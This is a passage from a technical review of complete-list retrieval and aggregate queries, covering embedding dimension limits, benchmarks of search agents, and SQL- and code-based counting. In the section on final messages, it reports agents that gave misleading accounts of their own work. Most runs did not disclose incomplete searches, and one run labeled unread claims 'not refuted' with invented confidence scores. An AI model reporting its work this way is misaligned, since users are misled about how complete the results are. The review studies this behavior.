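where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The proof is a packing argument. Two questions that return different sets must have vectors at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. All these balls lie inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

With a score gap of 0.2 (γ = 0.1), a collection of a million documents gives these minimum dimensions:

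| Documents per answer (k) | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum dimensions | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |

Web-scale search mostly uses vectors with fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest vectors in research have about 4,096. If users could ask for any set of answers, the bound would limit search for lists of hundreds but not for questions with two answers. Users actually ask for only a tiny fraction of the possible sets, so the requirement is much weaker in practice.

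The number of dimensions needed depends heavily on the required gap in scores. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that without a required gap, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents. But the differences in score may then be so small that rounding errors destroy them. They also prove that the largest possible gap is about 1/√k, and that a gap of that order requires a number of dimensions proportional to k × log(n/k). This number grows slowly with the size of the collection but almost in proportion to the length of the list. For lists of 100, the largest possible gap is about 0.1, so no number of dimensions could provide the gap of 0.2 assumed in the table.

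### The LIMIT scores

The LIMIT dataset has 50,000 documents about invented people and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?". Each question has exactly two correct documents, which always come from the same set of 46. Those 46 documents can form 1,035 pairs, so the questions cover nearly every pair. The table shows the completeness that Weller and colleagues measured in the full collection and in a small version with only those 46 documents.

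| Retriever | Dimensions | Full, top 2 | Full, top 100 | Small, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | one per word | 85.7% | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | many vectors | 23.1% | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| Promptriever 8B | 4,096 | 3.0% | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GritLM 7B | 4,096 | 2.4% | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 1.6% | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 0.8% | 4.8% | 19.0% |

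Degenhart and colleagues later measured 93.0% for ModernColBERT in the top 100, far above the 54.8% here. They suspect that differences in data handling or scoring explain the gap. They also found very low scores for single vectors, so the main contrast holds.

The theorem can't explain these failures. For pairs among 46 documents, it requires at least 3 dimensions at a score gap of 0.2. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions were enough when they optimized the vectors directly against the known correct answers, yet models with 4,096 dimensions failed. Fine-tuning an encoder on similar questions raised the share of correct documents it returned in its top 10 results to at most 2.8%, while fine-tuning on the test questions themselves raised it to nearly 100%.

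In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) separated the two possible causes on 20 datasets. They kept each encoder's document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to calculate a good vector for each question. These vectors reached at least 95% completeness on nearly all the datasets, while the encoders' own question vectors rarely exceeded 50% and often stayed below 25%. On LIMIT, a fine-tuned Qwen3 encoder learned its training questions perfectly but scored 6.8% on new ones, even though the correct documents for those had all appeared in training.

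In these tests, the main obstacle was turning a question into the right vector, not a shortage of room among the documents. The exception is a collection of COVID-19 research where half of the questions have 529 or more correct documents, and the theory predicts trouble for lists that long. Wikum and colleagues also prove that turning questions into the right vectors can be very hard to learn, though only for an artificial task and a restricted class of learning methods.

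Vector dimension may also matter more in compact systems. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026), a study of product search with vectors of up to 384 dimensions, attributes 40% of 500 failed searches to too few dimensions. The failures were classified by hand, which is weaker evidence than directly calculating what the vectors allow.

### Other ways to search

Each alternative to a single vector has its own weakness. Keyword search does well on LIMIT because the question and the document share a word. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small collection's documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", the score of BM25, a keyword search method, fell by more than 89%, below the scores of most single-vector models.

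Models with many vectors per document compare every token of the question with every token of the document, keep the best match for each question token, and add up the results. "Apples" in the question can then match "apples" in the document directly, and the other items in a long list of likes don't blur the comparison. The fine-tuned ModernColBERT that Wikum and colleagues tested got 99.8% on new LIMIT questions. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) adds theoretical support by constructing relevance patterns for which a single vector would need exponentially many dimensions. However, models with many vectors need a larger index and more comparisons per question. On QUEST, ModernColBERT also found fewer of the answers than the best single-vector models.

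Reranking adds a slower model that reads the question and a candidate document together. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, and it answered every question correctly. Degenhart and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B ranked candidates almost perfectly on LIMIT+ (0.97) and well on QUEST (0.89). But their test was easy because the candidates included every correct document and only ten wrong ones.

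A reranker can't recover a document that the first search missed. If Qwen3's top 100 results contain 4.8% of the correct documents, even a perfect reranker can't return more than 4.8% of them from that list. Merging keyword and embedding search results gives the reranker a broader list, but it still can't return documents missing from the merged list.

### Searching again for what is missing

A system can also use the passages it has found to look for those it missed. *RVR* (Qian, Chen and Choi, 2026) describes a method called retrieve-verify-retrieve. A first search returns 100 passages, and a language model marks each as relevant or not. The system then adds up to six of the passages marked relevant to the question and searches again with a second retriever, trained to find correct passages not already in its input. The final 100 passages are those marked relevant in the first round, plus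 enough from the second to reach 100.

The main test of the two-round method used QAMPARI, a set of questions with about 14 answers each on average, and searched 25.9 million Wikipedia passages. An answer counted as found if its text appeared anywhere in the 100 retrieved passages, so some matches may be accidental. The table compares the two-round method with a single search by a fine-tuned retriever.

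| Retriever | Answers found: one search | Two rounds | Questions with every answer found: one search | Two rounds | Seconds per question: one search | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 63.2% | 66.8% | 28.6% | 31.6% | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B | 63.5% | 67.3% | 26.9% | 31.4% | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| INF-Retriever 1.5B | 66.0% | 68.7% | 29.3% | 33.7% | 3.8 | 8.5 |

Each question takes two searches instead of one, plus up to 100 judgments by a 30-billion-parameter model. The second retriever also needs its own index, which doubles the memory for vectors. The second round adds about 0.7 new answers per question to the roughly 7 from the first.

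The model that checks the passages is a weak point. It accepted 74% of the relevant passages, but only 34% of the passages it accepted were relevant, so the second search often started from misleading text. With a perfect checker that knew the answers, the share of fully answered questions would have risen further, to between 33.6% and 36.3%. The gains from additional rounds stopped after the second with the real checker but continued with the perfect one.

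The method transferred to QUEST without training on its questions. Over the same 25.9 million passages, the best retriever's completeness rose from 26.6% to 30.5%, and the share of questions for which it found every answer rose from 4.8% to 6.0%.

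## Agents asked to find every item

A retrieval system that searches once or twice gives the model a fixed number of passages. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search engine or a program it has written, reads the result and chooses the next step, until it decides that the task is finished. An agent isn't limited to 20 or 100 passages, so the k/N ceiling need not apply. But it has to choose how to search, how much to read and when to stop, and each choice can leave items out.

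Measuring those omissions requires knowing the complete answer in advance. Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, therefore used closed collections in which every document already has a label. (They are a different group from Zhang, Meng and colleagues, who tested models on listing fixed sets from memory.)

### Ten collections with known answers

The researchers built ten tasks from existing datasets in fact-checking, programming, law and medicine. In each task, an agent must find every document that meets a condition, and about 5% of the collection does. Each agent ran on ten random halves of each collection, for a total of 100 runs per agent.

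The three agents tested were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which ran in Codex, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which ran in Claude Code. Codex and Claude Code are programs that let a model read files and write and run code. Each agent received a question and a folder with one file per document, and had no internet access. The last three columns show average completeness on the half-size collections.

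| Task | Documents in full collection | What to find | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 290,956 | Statements that their passage contradicts | 20.3% | 26.0% | 75.4% |
| CLERC | 60,139 | Court passages citing a given case, with the citation hidden | 51.7% | 74.0% | 77.2% |
| CaseHOLD | 50,579 | Court passages that misdescribe a cited case | 24.0% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
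| FEVEROUS | 50,505 | Claims that Wikipedia evidence refutes | 55.3% | 60.0% | 85.8% |
| CUAD | 8,306 | Contract clauses of a given type | 91.0% | 91.2% | 90.7% |
| Evidence Inference | 8,162 | Trial results where the treatment lowered the outcome | 78.0% | 86.2% | 97.2% |
| HoVer | 7,248 | Claims that the attached articles don't support | 72.6% | 74.7% | 87.9% |
| BioDEX | 7,108 | Papers reporting a given drug reaction | 74.6% | 76.2% | 78.1% |
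| Codeforces + CodeNet | 6,109 | Programs that failed a contest's hidden tests | 65.1% | 78.4% | 95.6% |
| MedQA+ | 4,676 | Clinical notes containing an error | 95.5% | 95.8% | 96.7% |
| Average | | | 62.8% | 69.6% | 81.9% |

Opus 5.5 also had the best F1, at 64.4%, compared with 61.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 56.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. All three did well on CUAD and MedQA+, whose collections contain only 0.6 to 0.7 million tokens, about as much as a model's context window can hold.

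### Finding documents and judging them

An agent can miss a document by never reading it or by reading and misjudging it. To measure judgment separately, Zhang and colleagues gave the agents samples of 100 documents per task, half of them correct answers. All three agents scored between 92.9% and 94.0% F1. The researchers conclude that finding the documents is much harder than classifying them.

The 30-point drop in F1 overstates this, because precision falls when correct answers are rare, as it did in the scan for natives of Bergen. On the samples, Opus 5.5 found 93.4% of the correct documents with a precision of 94.8%, so it wrongly accepted about 5% of the others. With the same error rates and only 5% of documents correct, its precision would be about 49% and its F1 about 0.64. That is almost exactly what it scored, and this calculation includes no failure of search at all. (It treats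 the ten tasks as one, so it is only a rough guide.)

Completeness is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the number of wrong documents. It fell by about 30 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 23 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for Opus 5.5. It also fell when the researchers used all of each collection instead of a tenth of it, from 80.0% to 48.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 84.3% to 53.1% for GPT-6 Astra, but only from 84.2% to 81.2% for Opus 5.5.

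Zhang and colleagues also checked which documents the models had seen, by looking for each document's distinctive five-word sequences in the output of the agents' tools. On NLI, CLERC and CaseHOLD, between 84% and 98% of the correct documents that the OpenAI agents missed had never appeared in that output. When at least half of a correct document's sequences had appeared, the agents returned it 91% of the time. These agents therefore missed documents mainly because their searches didn't find them.

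### Two ways through 290,956 documents

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text supports or contradicts another. Each document in the NLI collection pairs a passage with a statement. In one correct answer, the statement calls Mauritania a People's Republic, but the passage gives its official name as the Islamic Republic of Mauritania. The full collection contains 11,638 such contradictions.

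GPT-6.1 Sol printed 295 documents and then wrote a program that looked for signs of contradiction, such as negation, conflicting numbers or dates, and actions that can't happen together. It ran the program on the whole collection, read samples of the matches, tightened the rules that had produced false matches, and repeated this several times. One rule had wrongly flagged a statement that many places on Earth lack friendly people, because the passage said that visitors to one place would meet friendly people. Rules like these catch only the forms of contradiction that their author thought of, and the Mauritania example contains no negation, number or date.

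Opus 5.5 split the collection into 179 files and gave each to a sub-agent, a separate copy of a model that works on part of the task. To save money, the researchers limited the sub-agents to Claude Haiku 5.5. Opus 5.5 told the sub-agents to read every pair without using scripts and to label it as a contradiction, as supported or as neither, with a question mark if they were unsure. After a trial on one file, it ran the rest and merged the labels.

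| | GPT-6.1 Sol, rules | Opus 5.5, sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Documents whose text reached a model | 3,147 | 290,956 |
| Documents returned | 3,260 | 16,888 |
| Correct documents returned | 2,057 | 9,279 |
| Completeness | 17.7% | 79.7% |
| Precision | 63.1% | 54.9% |

Of the 2,057 correct documents that GPT-6.1 Sol returned, 1,523 had never appeared in its context, so rules can find many answers that the model never reads. But its rules missed more than four-fifths of the answers.

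The sub-agents marked 11,727 pairs as definite contradictions and 5,161 as uncertain. Opus 5.5 read 30 of the uncertain pairs, judged about 23 to be real contradictions, and kept all 5,161. By the dataset's labels, only 26.4% of the uncertain pairs were contradictions, so a random sample of 30 would contain about eight. Chance doesn't explain the gap between eight and 23. Either Opus 5.5 applied a looser standard than the dataset or some of the labels are wrong. Keeping the uncertain pairs raised completeness from 68.0% to 79.7% but lowered F1 from about 0.68 to 0.65.

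The same choice determines the answer to an aggregate query. If asked how many statements contradict their passage, GPT-6.1 Sol would have answered 3,260 and Opus 5.5 would have answered 16,888. The correct number is 11,638. If Opus 5.5 had returned only the contradictions it judged definite, its count would have been within 1% of the correct number, but a third of the list would have been wrong.

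### What the rules and the readers missed

On the programming task, GPT-6.1 Sol ran each program on the examples printed with the problem and investigated those that failed. Of the 305 rejected programs in the full collection, 221 passed all the examples and failed only on the contest's hidden tests. GPT-6.1 Sol missed 197 of these. The sub-agents under Opus 5.5 compared each program with the problem statement, and Opus 5.5 returned 214 of the 221, but it also returned 207 programs that the contest had accepted.

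On FEVEROUS, GPT-6 Astra picked out claims containing words that didn't appear in the evidence. This filter missed a false claim that swapped two reviewers' ratings, because both numbers appeared in the evidence.

Opus 5.5 sometimes left documents unread or only partly read. On BioDEX, it first selected papers by keyword, then gave its sub-agents each paper's title, a shortened abstract and up to seven matching sentences per reaction. One paper described a patient with COVID-19 and a low platelet count. It had 18 matching sentences, and the seven given to the sub-agent left out a passage saying that a drug might have caused the low count. The sub-agent scored the paper 0.15, below Opus 5.5's cutoff of 0.4, and no model opened the full text.

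Agents can also misjudge text they have read. On CaseHOLD, the sub-agents saw most of the text of 81% of the documents, yet Opus 5.5 found only about a third of the answers. On MedQA+, Opus 5.5 told the first group of sub-agents that around half of the notes contained an error, when fewer than 4% did. It then had a second group check every note without being told this. In one run, both groups had flagged 71 of the 85 notes that Opus 5.5 wrongly returned, so agreement between copies of the same model is weak evidence that a note contains an error.

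### A plain scan by a weaker model

Zhang and colleagues compared the agents with a fixed program that made no choices about what to read. It sent the documents, up to 20 at a time, to GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, and collected the ones the model selected. The table shows averages over the ten tasks, using half of each collection, and the total cost of doing all ten once. "Text processed" is the number of new tokens the models read or wrote, divided by the number of tokens in the collection.

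| Method | Completeness | Precision | F1 | Text processed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, full scan | 80.8% | 43.5% | 54.5% | 1.61× | $29 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.8% | 64.9% | 56.4% | 0.06× | $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.6% | 65.0% | 61.0% | 0.08× | $173 |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.9% | 60.9% | 64.4% | 2.56× | $317 |

(The F1 column averages the scores of the separate tasks, so it doesn't follow from the two columns before it.)

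The scan came within about one point of Opus 5.5 on completeness for less than a tenth of the cost. It also cost less than GPT-6.1 Sol, which processed much less new text but was charged repeatedly for rereading its own earlier steps. The scan figures come from one half of each collection and the agents' figures from ten, so small differences mean little.

More than half of the documents the scan selected were wrong. A stronger model could check them with a modest amount of computation, since on NLI the scan selected only about 10,000 of 145,478 documents. Zhang and colleagues suggest this second stage but report no scores for it. Like any reranker, it could improve precision but not recover the 19% of answers that the scan missed.

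Precision was probably higher for every method than the table shows. Another model, GPT-6.2 Sol, checked 1,000 documents that the agents had returned but the labels counted as wrong. It judged that 58.5% were correct, ranging from none on CLERC to 95% on HoVer. If those judgments are right, the precision of Opus 5.5 was above 80%, and the collections contain more correct answers than the labels show, which makes the completeness figures less certain. The checker may be somewhat biased, because it comes from the same company as two of the agents and found label errors more often in their answers than in those of Opus 5.5.

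### Final messages about what is missing

An agent's user normally sees only the list and a short message. Zhang and colleagues read the final messages from the 300 runs on half-size collections and sorted the messages by what the agent disclosed in them.

| Agent | Results may be incomplete | Only a limitation of the method | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6 | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 0 | 90 |
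| Opus 5.5 | 72 | 27 | 1 |

In 184 of the 200 Codex runs, the agent's message did not indicate that the search was incomplete, although the agent had usually read only a small part of the collection. The message did indicate this in the other 16 runs, 14 of which were on NLI. In one of the 16, the agent wrote that "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed". Such a warning lets the user decide what to do with a partial list that would otherwise look complete.

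Opus 5.5 gave warnings most often, but its users needed them least because its lists were the most complete. A warning that appears in 72% of runs also doesn't identify which lists have large gaps. Estimating the size of a gap would take extra work, such as checking a random sample of the rejected documents. No model ran in both programs, so the study can't show whether the difference comes from the models or the programs.

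Some runs left records that were more misleading than no record at all. In one FEVEROUS run, GPT-6 Astra's final program marked every claim without a verdict as "not refuted", including claims the model had never read. It gave each one a confidence score of 0.72 to 0.90, based on how many of the claim's words appeared in the evidence. The run missed 40% of the refuted claims.

### Lists compiled from the open web

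Google released DeepSearchQA in December 2025 alongside a new version of its research agent (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025, *Build with Gemini Deep Research*). It contains 900 questions in 17 fields (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026, *DeepSearchQA*). Some have a single answer, but many require a list, such as every country that had one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023.

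The questions test whether an agent can collect items from several sources, recognize when two names refer to the same thing, and decide when to stop. Deciding when to stop is hard because nothing on the web shows that a list is complete, so an agent can't easily tell whether no more items exist or it just hasn't found them. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the proposed answer. The team then resolved disagreements and dropped ambiguous questions.

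The scoring separates lists that are exactly right from those that omit something, those that include everything but add wrong items, and those with nothing correct. These were some of the first results:

| System | Exactly right | Some answers missing | Complete, with wrong items | Nothing correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 81.9% |
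| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 12.6% | 8.1% | 14.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 19.9% | 73.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0% | 21.2% | 4.2% | 50.7% | 40.2% |

Google's agent left out answers only slightly more often than it added extra ones to a complete list. In one case, GPT-5 Pro found the spreadsheet that should have contained all the data, couldn't open it, and stopped. Google's agent couldn't open it either, but searched elsewhere and got part of the answer. Gupta and colleagues report that sampling eight attempts per question instead of one raised the share of exactly right answers from 67.2% to 85.7%, but a user would benefit only if there were a way to identify the right attempt.

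Scores have risen quickly since then. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, from July 2026, lists F1 scores of 95.0% for Kimi K3, 94.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 93.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the commentator thezvi, repeats Anthropic's figure of 94.2% for Claude Mythos 5. OpenRouter (2026), which sells access to many models, varied the search engine and the number of searches allowed. As of August 14, its best result was 77.0% accuracy, from Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 rounds of search. Accuracy is a different measure from F1, and if it counts only lists that are exactly right, 77% could be consistent with an F1 above 90%.

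A likely reason for the gap between the benchmarks is that many of the published DeepSearchQA examples draw on official statistics, where a government agency or company has already put the relevant facts in a table. In MExAS nobody had compiled the list, and the agent had to judge each document. Weaker models don't explain the gap, because Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.8 but scored only 64.4% on MExAS.

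### Complete lists with incomplete rows

*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) tests whether agents can find every member of a set and fill in several facts about each one. It contains 228 tables on Korean subjects such as elections, sports seasons and dynasties. One question asks for the elected head of each of 17 provinces in two successive local elections, with the winner's party, age and vote share, and the turnout. The correct table has 34 rows, and each winner's age is on a different page from the election result.

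An agent built each reference table by searching the web. A second agent then listed the members again from the question alone, and Jeong kept the table only if the two lists largely agreed. A separate check looked up the other facts again and dropped columns that didn't match. A native speaker checked a sample. Using agents makes the tables cheap to produce, but two agents that search the same web may omit the same obscure member.

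The scores below are F1 for the list of members, F1 for whole rows (every fact in the row must be right) and the share of tables without any error.

| Model | Members, F1 | Whole rows, F1 | Perfect tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 53.7% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.1% | 52.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.2% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.4% | 45.0% | 12.3% |

Errors add up across a row as they do across a long list. If a row has five facts and each is independently right 90% of the time, only 59% of rows are entirely right. The automatic scorer also counts some differences in wording as errors. When Jeong had a language model look for these, whole-row scores rose by 0.8 to 4.9 points, but most of the gap remained.

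Average whole-row scores were about the same for tables of 8 to 15 rows (35.4%) and those with more than 30 (35.0%), probably because many of the largest tables are sports seasons that websites already list in full.

Jeong also found that models that searched more did not produce better tables. Qwen3.6 35B made 66 tool calls per table and had a whole-row score of 16%, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 26 and scored 53%. A weak model may search a lot because it isn't finding what it needs, so this comparison between models doesn't show that extra searching is useless to any one model. OpenRouter's best DeepSearchQA score, for instance, came with the largest of its three search budgets.

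### Closed collections and the open web

The two kinds of test use different standards for completeness. In a closed collection, researchers can label every document, so they know how many answers exist and can check whether an agent read the ones it missed. They can also enlarge the collection while keeping the question the same, as Zhang and colleagues did to link the OpenAI agents' omissions to the amount of text. These tests are less realistic, though, because people seldom have a folder of passages in which each document can be judged on its own.

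Because nobody can label the whole web, the answer key for a DeepSearchQA or Ko-WideSearch question is a list that people or agents compiled. If an agent finds a correct item that was too obscure for them to find, it counts as an error. A score of 95% therefore means close agreement with the best available list, which may have gaps. Web pages also change after the answers are fixed, and an agent might come across the answers online, which is why Jeong provides the questions and tables only on request. These tests are still the better guide to questions that people actually ask, because an agent must find the sources as well as read them.

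### Stopping too early

An agent that has found several good answers has no obvious reason to keep searching. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on sites designed to steer them toward particular products. In the hardest set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, and every time it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought an acceptable product that wasn't the best one. Finding the best product is an aggregate query, a maximum over the whole catalogue, so an agent that stops early can miss it, just as it can leave items off a list. The agents often said they had searched enough, both when they succeeded and when they failed, so users could learn little from the claim.

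An agent can reasonably stop early if the first results are a fair sample of the rest. But on a shopping site the seller decides which results come first, and a search engine's ranking can hide less prominent items.

*HALT* (2026) used a separate 3-billion-parameter model to check whether an agent had found evidence for every part of a question. On three sets of questions that each require several facts, a 7-billion-parameter agent stopped before passing this check in 51%, 64% and 79% of cases. The checker can be wrong, so these are estimates of how often the agent stopped too soon.

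Instructions about stopping may not solve the problem. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that judged each search result as they went. When one of them, Qwen3-8B, was given permission to stop, it stopped sooner, but regardless of what it had found. Models that were told their budget stopped at the deadline. The models didn't use a running count of useless results to decide when to stop, even when it was written into the context at every step. Larger models may behave differently, but at least one strong model also stopped too soon in the CAVEAT results.

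Some researchers have taken the decision to stop away from the agent. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), agents tended to settle on the first defensible explanation after one shallow pass, and rewording the prompt still left them to approve their own final answers. An outside program that blocked them from ending the run made them search further, though in one run the agent still kept its original answer. Such a program needs its own test for when to let a run end. For a full scan of a closed collection, it can check whether any documents remain unread, but that test doesn't work on the open web, where the number of unread pages is effectively unlimited.

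## Running the query as code

A program can check whether any document in a closed collection remains unread, and it can count a list of any length without error. But it can't easily work out that a contract that "runs for 24 months from January 1, 2025" expires on December 31, 2026. A language model can. A sensible division of labor therefore gives the reading to the model and the counting to the program. The model translates the question into a database query, or labels each record, and the program filters, joins and counts. (When GPT-6.1 Sol searched for contradictions with rules, it left most of the reading to the program too.)

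### One question, from text to answer

Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, gives "How many contracts expire this quarter?" as a typical question in a company. Suppose the company has five contracts and the current quarter runs from October to December 2026. A model reads each contract and fills in the last column of this table:

| Contract | What the text states | expiry_date |
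|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expires on November 30, 2026 | 2026-11-30 |
| 2 | Runs for 24 months from January 1, 2025 | 2026-12-31 |
| 3 | Ends on 03/11/2026 (British supplier) | 2026-03-11 |
| 4 | Expires on October 15, 2026, but renews for a year unless cancelled | 2026-10-15 |
| 5 | Expires on June 30, 2027 | 2027-06-30 |

A model then translates the question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases:

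```
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM contracts
WHERE expiry_date >= '2026-10-01'
  AND expiry_date < '2027-01-01';
```

The database keeps the rows whose date falls in the quarter (contracts 1, 2 and 4) and returns a count of 3. The count is exact for this table, but either the table or the query can be wrong.

Extraction failed for contract 3. Its British supplier wrote November 3 as 03/11, and the model read it as March 11, so the query left the contract out. The correct count is 4. A blank date would have had the same effect, because a SQL range filter drops rows with empty cells without a warning.

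Translating the question into a query can fail even when the table is right. The company's financial quarter may not match the calendar quarter, and the person asking may not regard contract 4 as expiring if it has already renewed. On that reading, the database returned the right count, 3, but counted the wrong contracts. The right ones are 1, 2 and 3. Replacing COUNT(*) with the contract numbers would expose the problem.

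Rows can also be missing or duplicated. No query can find a sixth contract that nobody uploaded, and if somebody uploaded contract 1 twice, the database counts it twice unless the query asks for distinct contracts.

Large public databases have the same weakness, since a query can't return a person whom Wikidata omits. But a query does return every answer that Wikidata contains, and running it again after an update refreshes the answer. Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025), in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, had GPT-4.1 write questions about Wikidata together with matching database queries, then reran the queries to remove questions based on outdated facts. A model's memory can't be refreshed this way, because its parameters stay the same until someone trains it again.

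### Counting by reading

Pasting all the contracts into the prompt and asking for the number would be simpler. Roig tested this approach with a benchmark called RIKER. A program fills a database with invented leases, sales visits and staff reviews, then uses templates to write documents from the records. Because the database exists before the documents, an SQL query gives the correct answer to each question without manual labeling.

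The models received every document in the prompt. Some questions, such as what the monthly rent is in a particular lease, needed one document. Others, such as how many leases a landlord has or who the tenants are, asked for an aggregate or a set. The table shows accuracy on both types for three open models from 2025.

| Text in the prompt | Documents | Qwen3-Coder 480B: one document | Many documents | Qwen3-Next 80B: one document | Many documents | GLM-4.6: one document | Many documents |
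|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 110 | 84.5% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 92.6% | 93.6% | 86.7% |
| 128,000 tokens | 369 | 87.6% | 70.6% | 94.0% | 80.8% | 91.4% | 69.1% |
| 200,000 tokens | 637 | 81.4% | 55.2% | 88.8% | 59.6% | 47.3% | 19.6% |

Qwen3-Coder was one of the steadier models. It found a single fact in 200,000 tokens almost as well as in 32,000, but its score fell by more than 30 points on questions that required combining documents. GLM-4.6 got worse at every task with the longer context.

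The longer prompts contained more leases as well as more text, so these results don't show whether length or the number of items caused the decline. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, provide evidence that the number of items matters. They asked Qwen3-32B, another open model, to count events in 20 records of an agent's actions, each short enough to fit in the prompt. Its accuracy was 100% when there were an average of 14 events to count, and 80% when the average was 53.

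Roig tested no closed models, and current models may do better at these lengths. But Roig's advice to split an aggregate query into many single-document lookups, which the tested models handled well, doesn't depend on a particular model.

### Questions that no column answers

A table prepared in advance helps only if it has the column the query needs. The table of the five contracts lists their expiry dates but not whether the supplier may raise its prices without notice.

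Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* with the question "How many papers apply to the legal domain?" One system, which had converted the papers into a graph of facts beforehand, failed because its graph had no category for the legal domain.

Their benchmark, AGGBench, has 362 such questions about a collection of research papers. About 1% of the 16,294 passages in the full version are relevant. They also built DFA, a system that works without a prepared table. It first clears up ambiguity in the question, then discards irrelevant passages in several rounds with tools such as keyword matching. If a round removes too much, the system can return to an earlier set. A model then judges the remaining passages, and the system merges duplicate names before counting.

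With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, DFA kept 21% of the relevant passages, while no other system found more than 9%. Yet its counts were off by 3.2 on average, compared with 2.3 for ordinary retrieval, which found less than 1% of the relevant passages. More than half of the benchmark's questions have five answers or fewer, so a system that finds almost nothing relevant can still come close by giving a small number. A low counting error is therefore weak evidence that a system found the right items. On a smaller collection without the unrelated papers, DFA kept 62% of the relevant passages and had the lowest average counting error, at 2.7.

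DFA still relies on a model to choose which passages to discard. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) instead let the model write a program that covers the whole text. The system stores the text as a variable in a Python session and shows the model only the text's length and first few lines. The model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, calls a language model on each piece, and stores the results in other variables. The code can then count or otherwise combine the results. The method is called recursive because a language model can call itself.

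The researchers tested it on part of OOLONG, a benchmark in which a model must assign a category to almost every entry in a long list and then answer a question about the totals. The lists are about 131,000 tokens long. They also made a harder version, OOLONG-Pairs, whose questions ask for pairs of entries that meet a condition. These are the scores for GPT-5, with the calls on pieces going to the cheaper GPT-5-mini:

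| Method | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the whole list | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 writes code, with no calls on pieces | 36.0% | 43.9% |
| The code calls a model on pieces | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| Calls can make further calls, up to three levels deep | 58.0% | 76.0% |

Models that could run code but couldn't call a model on pieces of the list did worse on OOLONG than models that read the list directly. The researchers saw the models with code fall back on keyword matching, which can't reliably identify a category that depends on meaning. Code still helped a great deal on questions about pairs, because a program can go through every combination and GPT-5 evidently couldn't on its own.

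The gain on OOLONG is modest. The test has only 50 questions, so 12 points is about six questions, and even the best version got more than 40% wrong. The method also depends on the model writing code that runs. With Qwen3-Coder in place of GPT-5, allowing a second level of calls lowered the OOLONG score from 48% to 26%, which the researchers blame on syntax errors that spread through the calls.

### Executing the count, then checking the query

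Yang and colleagues' TallyMem system counts with a fixed program instead of a language model. It turns the record of an agent's work into a ledger with one row per step, listing the tool used, the object and the outcome. For each question, a model writes a specification with a range of steps, a condition and an operation such as "count" or "list". The program applies the specification to the whole ledger and passes the result and the matching step numbers to the model that writes the answer.

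To test the counting alone, the researchers generated 645 questions whose correct events they could read directly from the raw logs. With Qwen3-32B, TallyMem answered 93.8% of them correctly, compared with 82.8% without its ledger.

The weaker system contains a simple program that counts actions whenever a question includes the words "how many times". On counting questions with that wording, it scored 100% for agents in simulated physical environments and 97.2% for agents writing software. When the researchers asked for the same counts with "how often", the program didn't run and the scores fell to 46.7% and 8.3%, because the model couldn't match the program by reading. TallyMem's results didn't depend on the wording.

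On a general benchmark of 2,496 questions about agents' histories, the ledger raised accuracy by only 1.3 points, from 69.8% to 71.1%. Few of those questions need a count. On the 212 questions where the system used the ledger's result, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 59.4%. On the edit histories of 99 software projects, which the researchers hadn't used to develop the system, accuracy rose from 35.2% to 49.0%.

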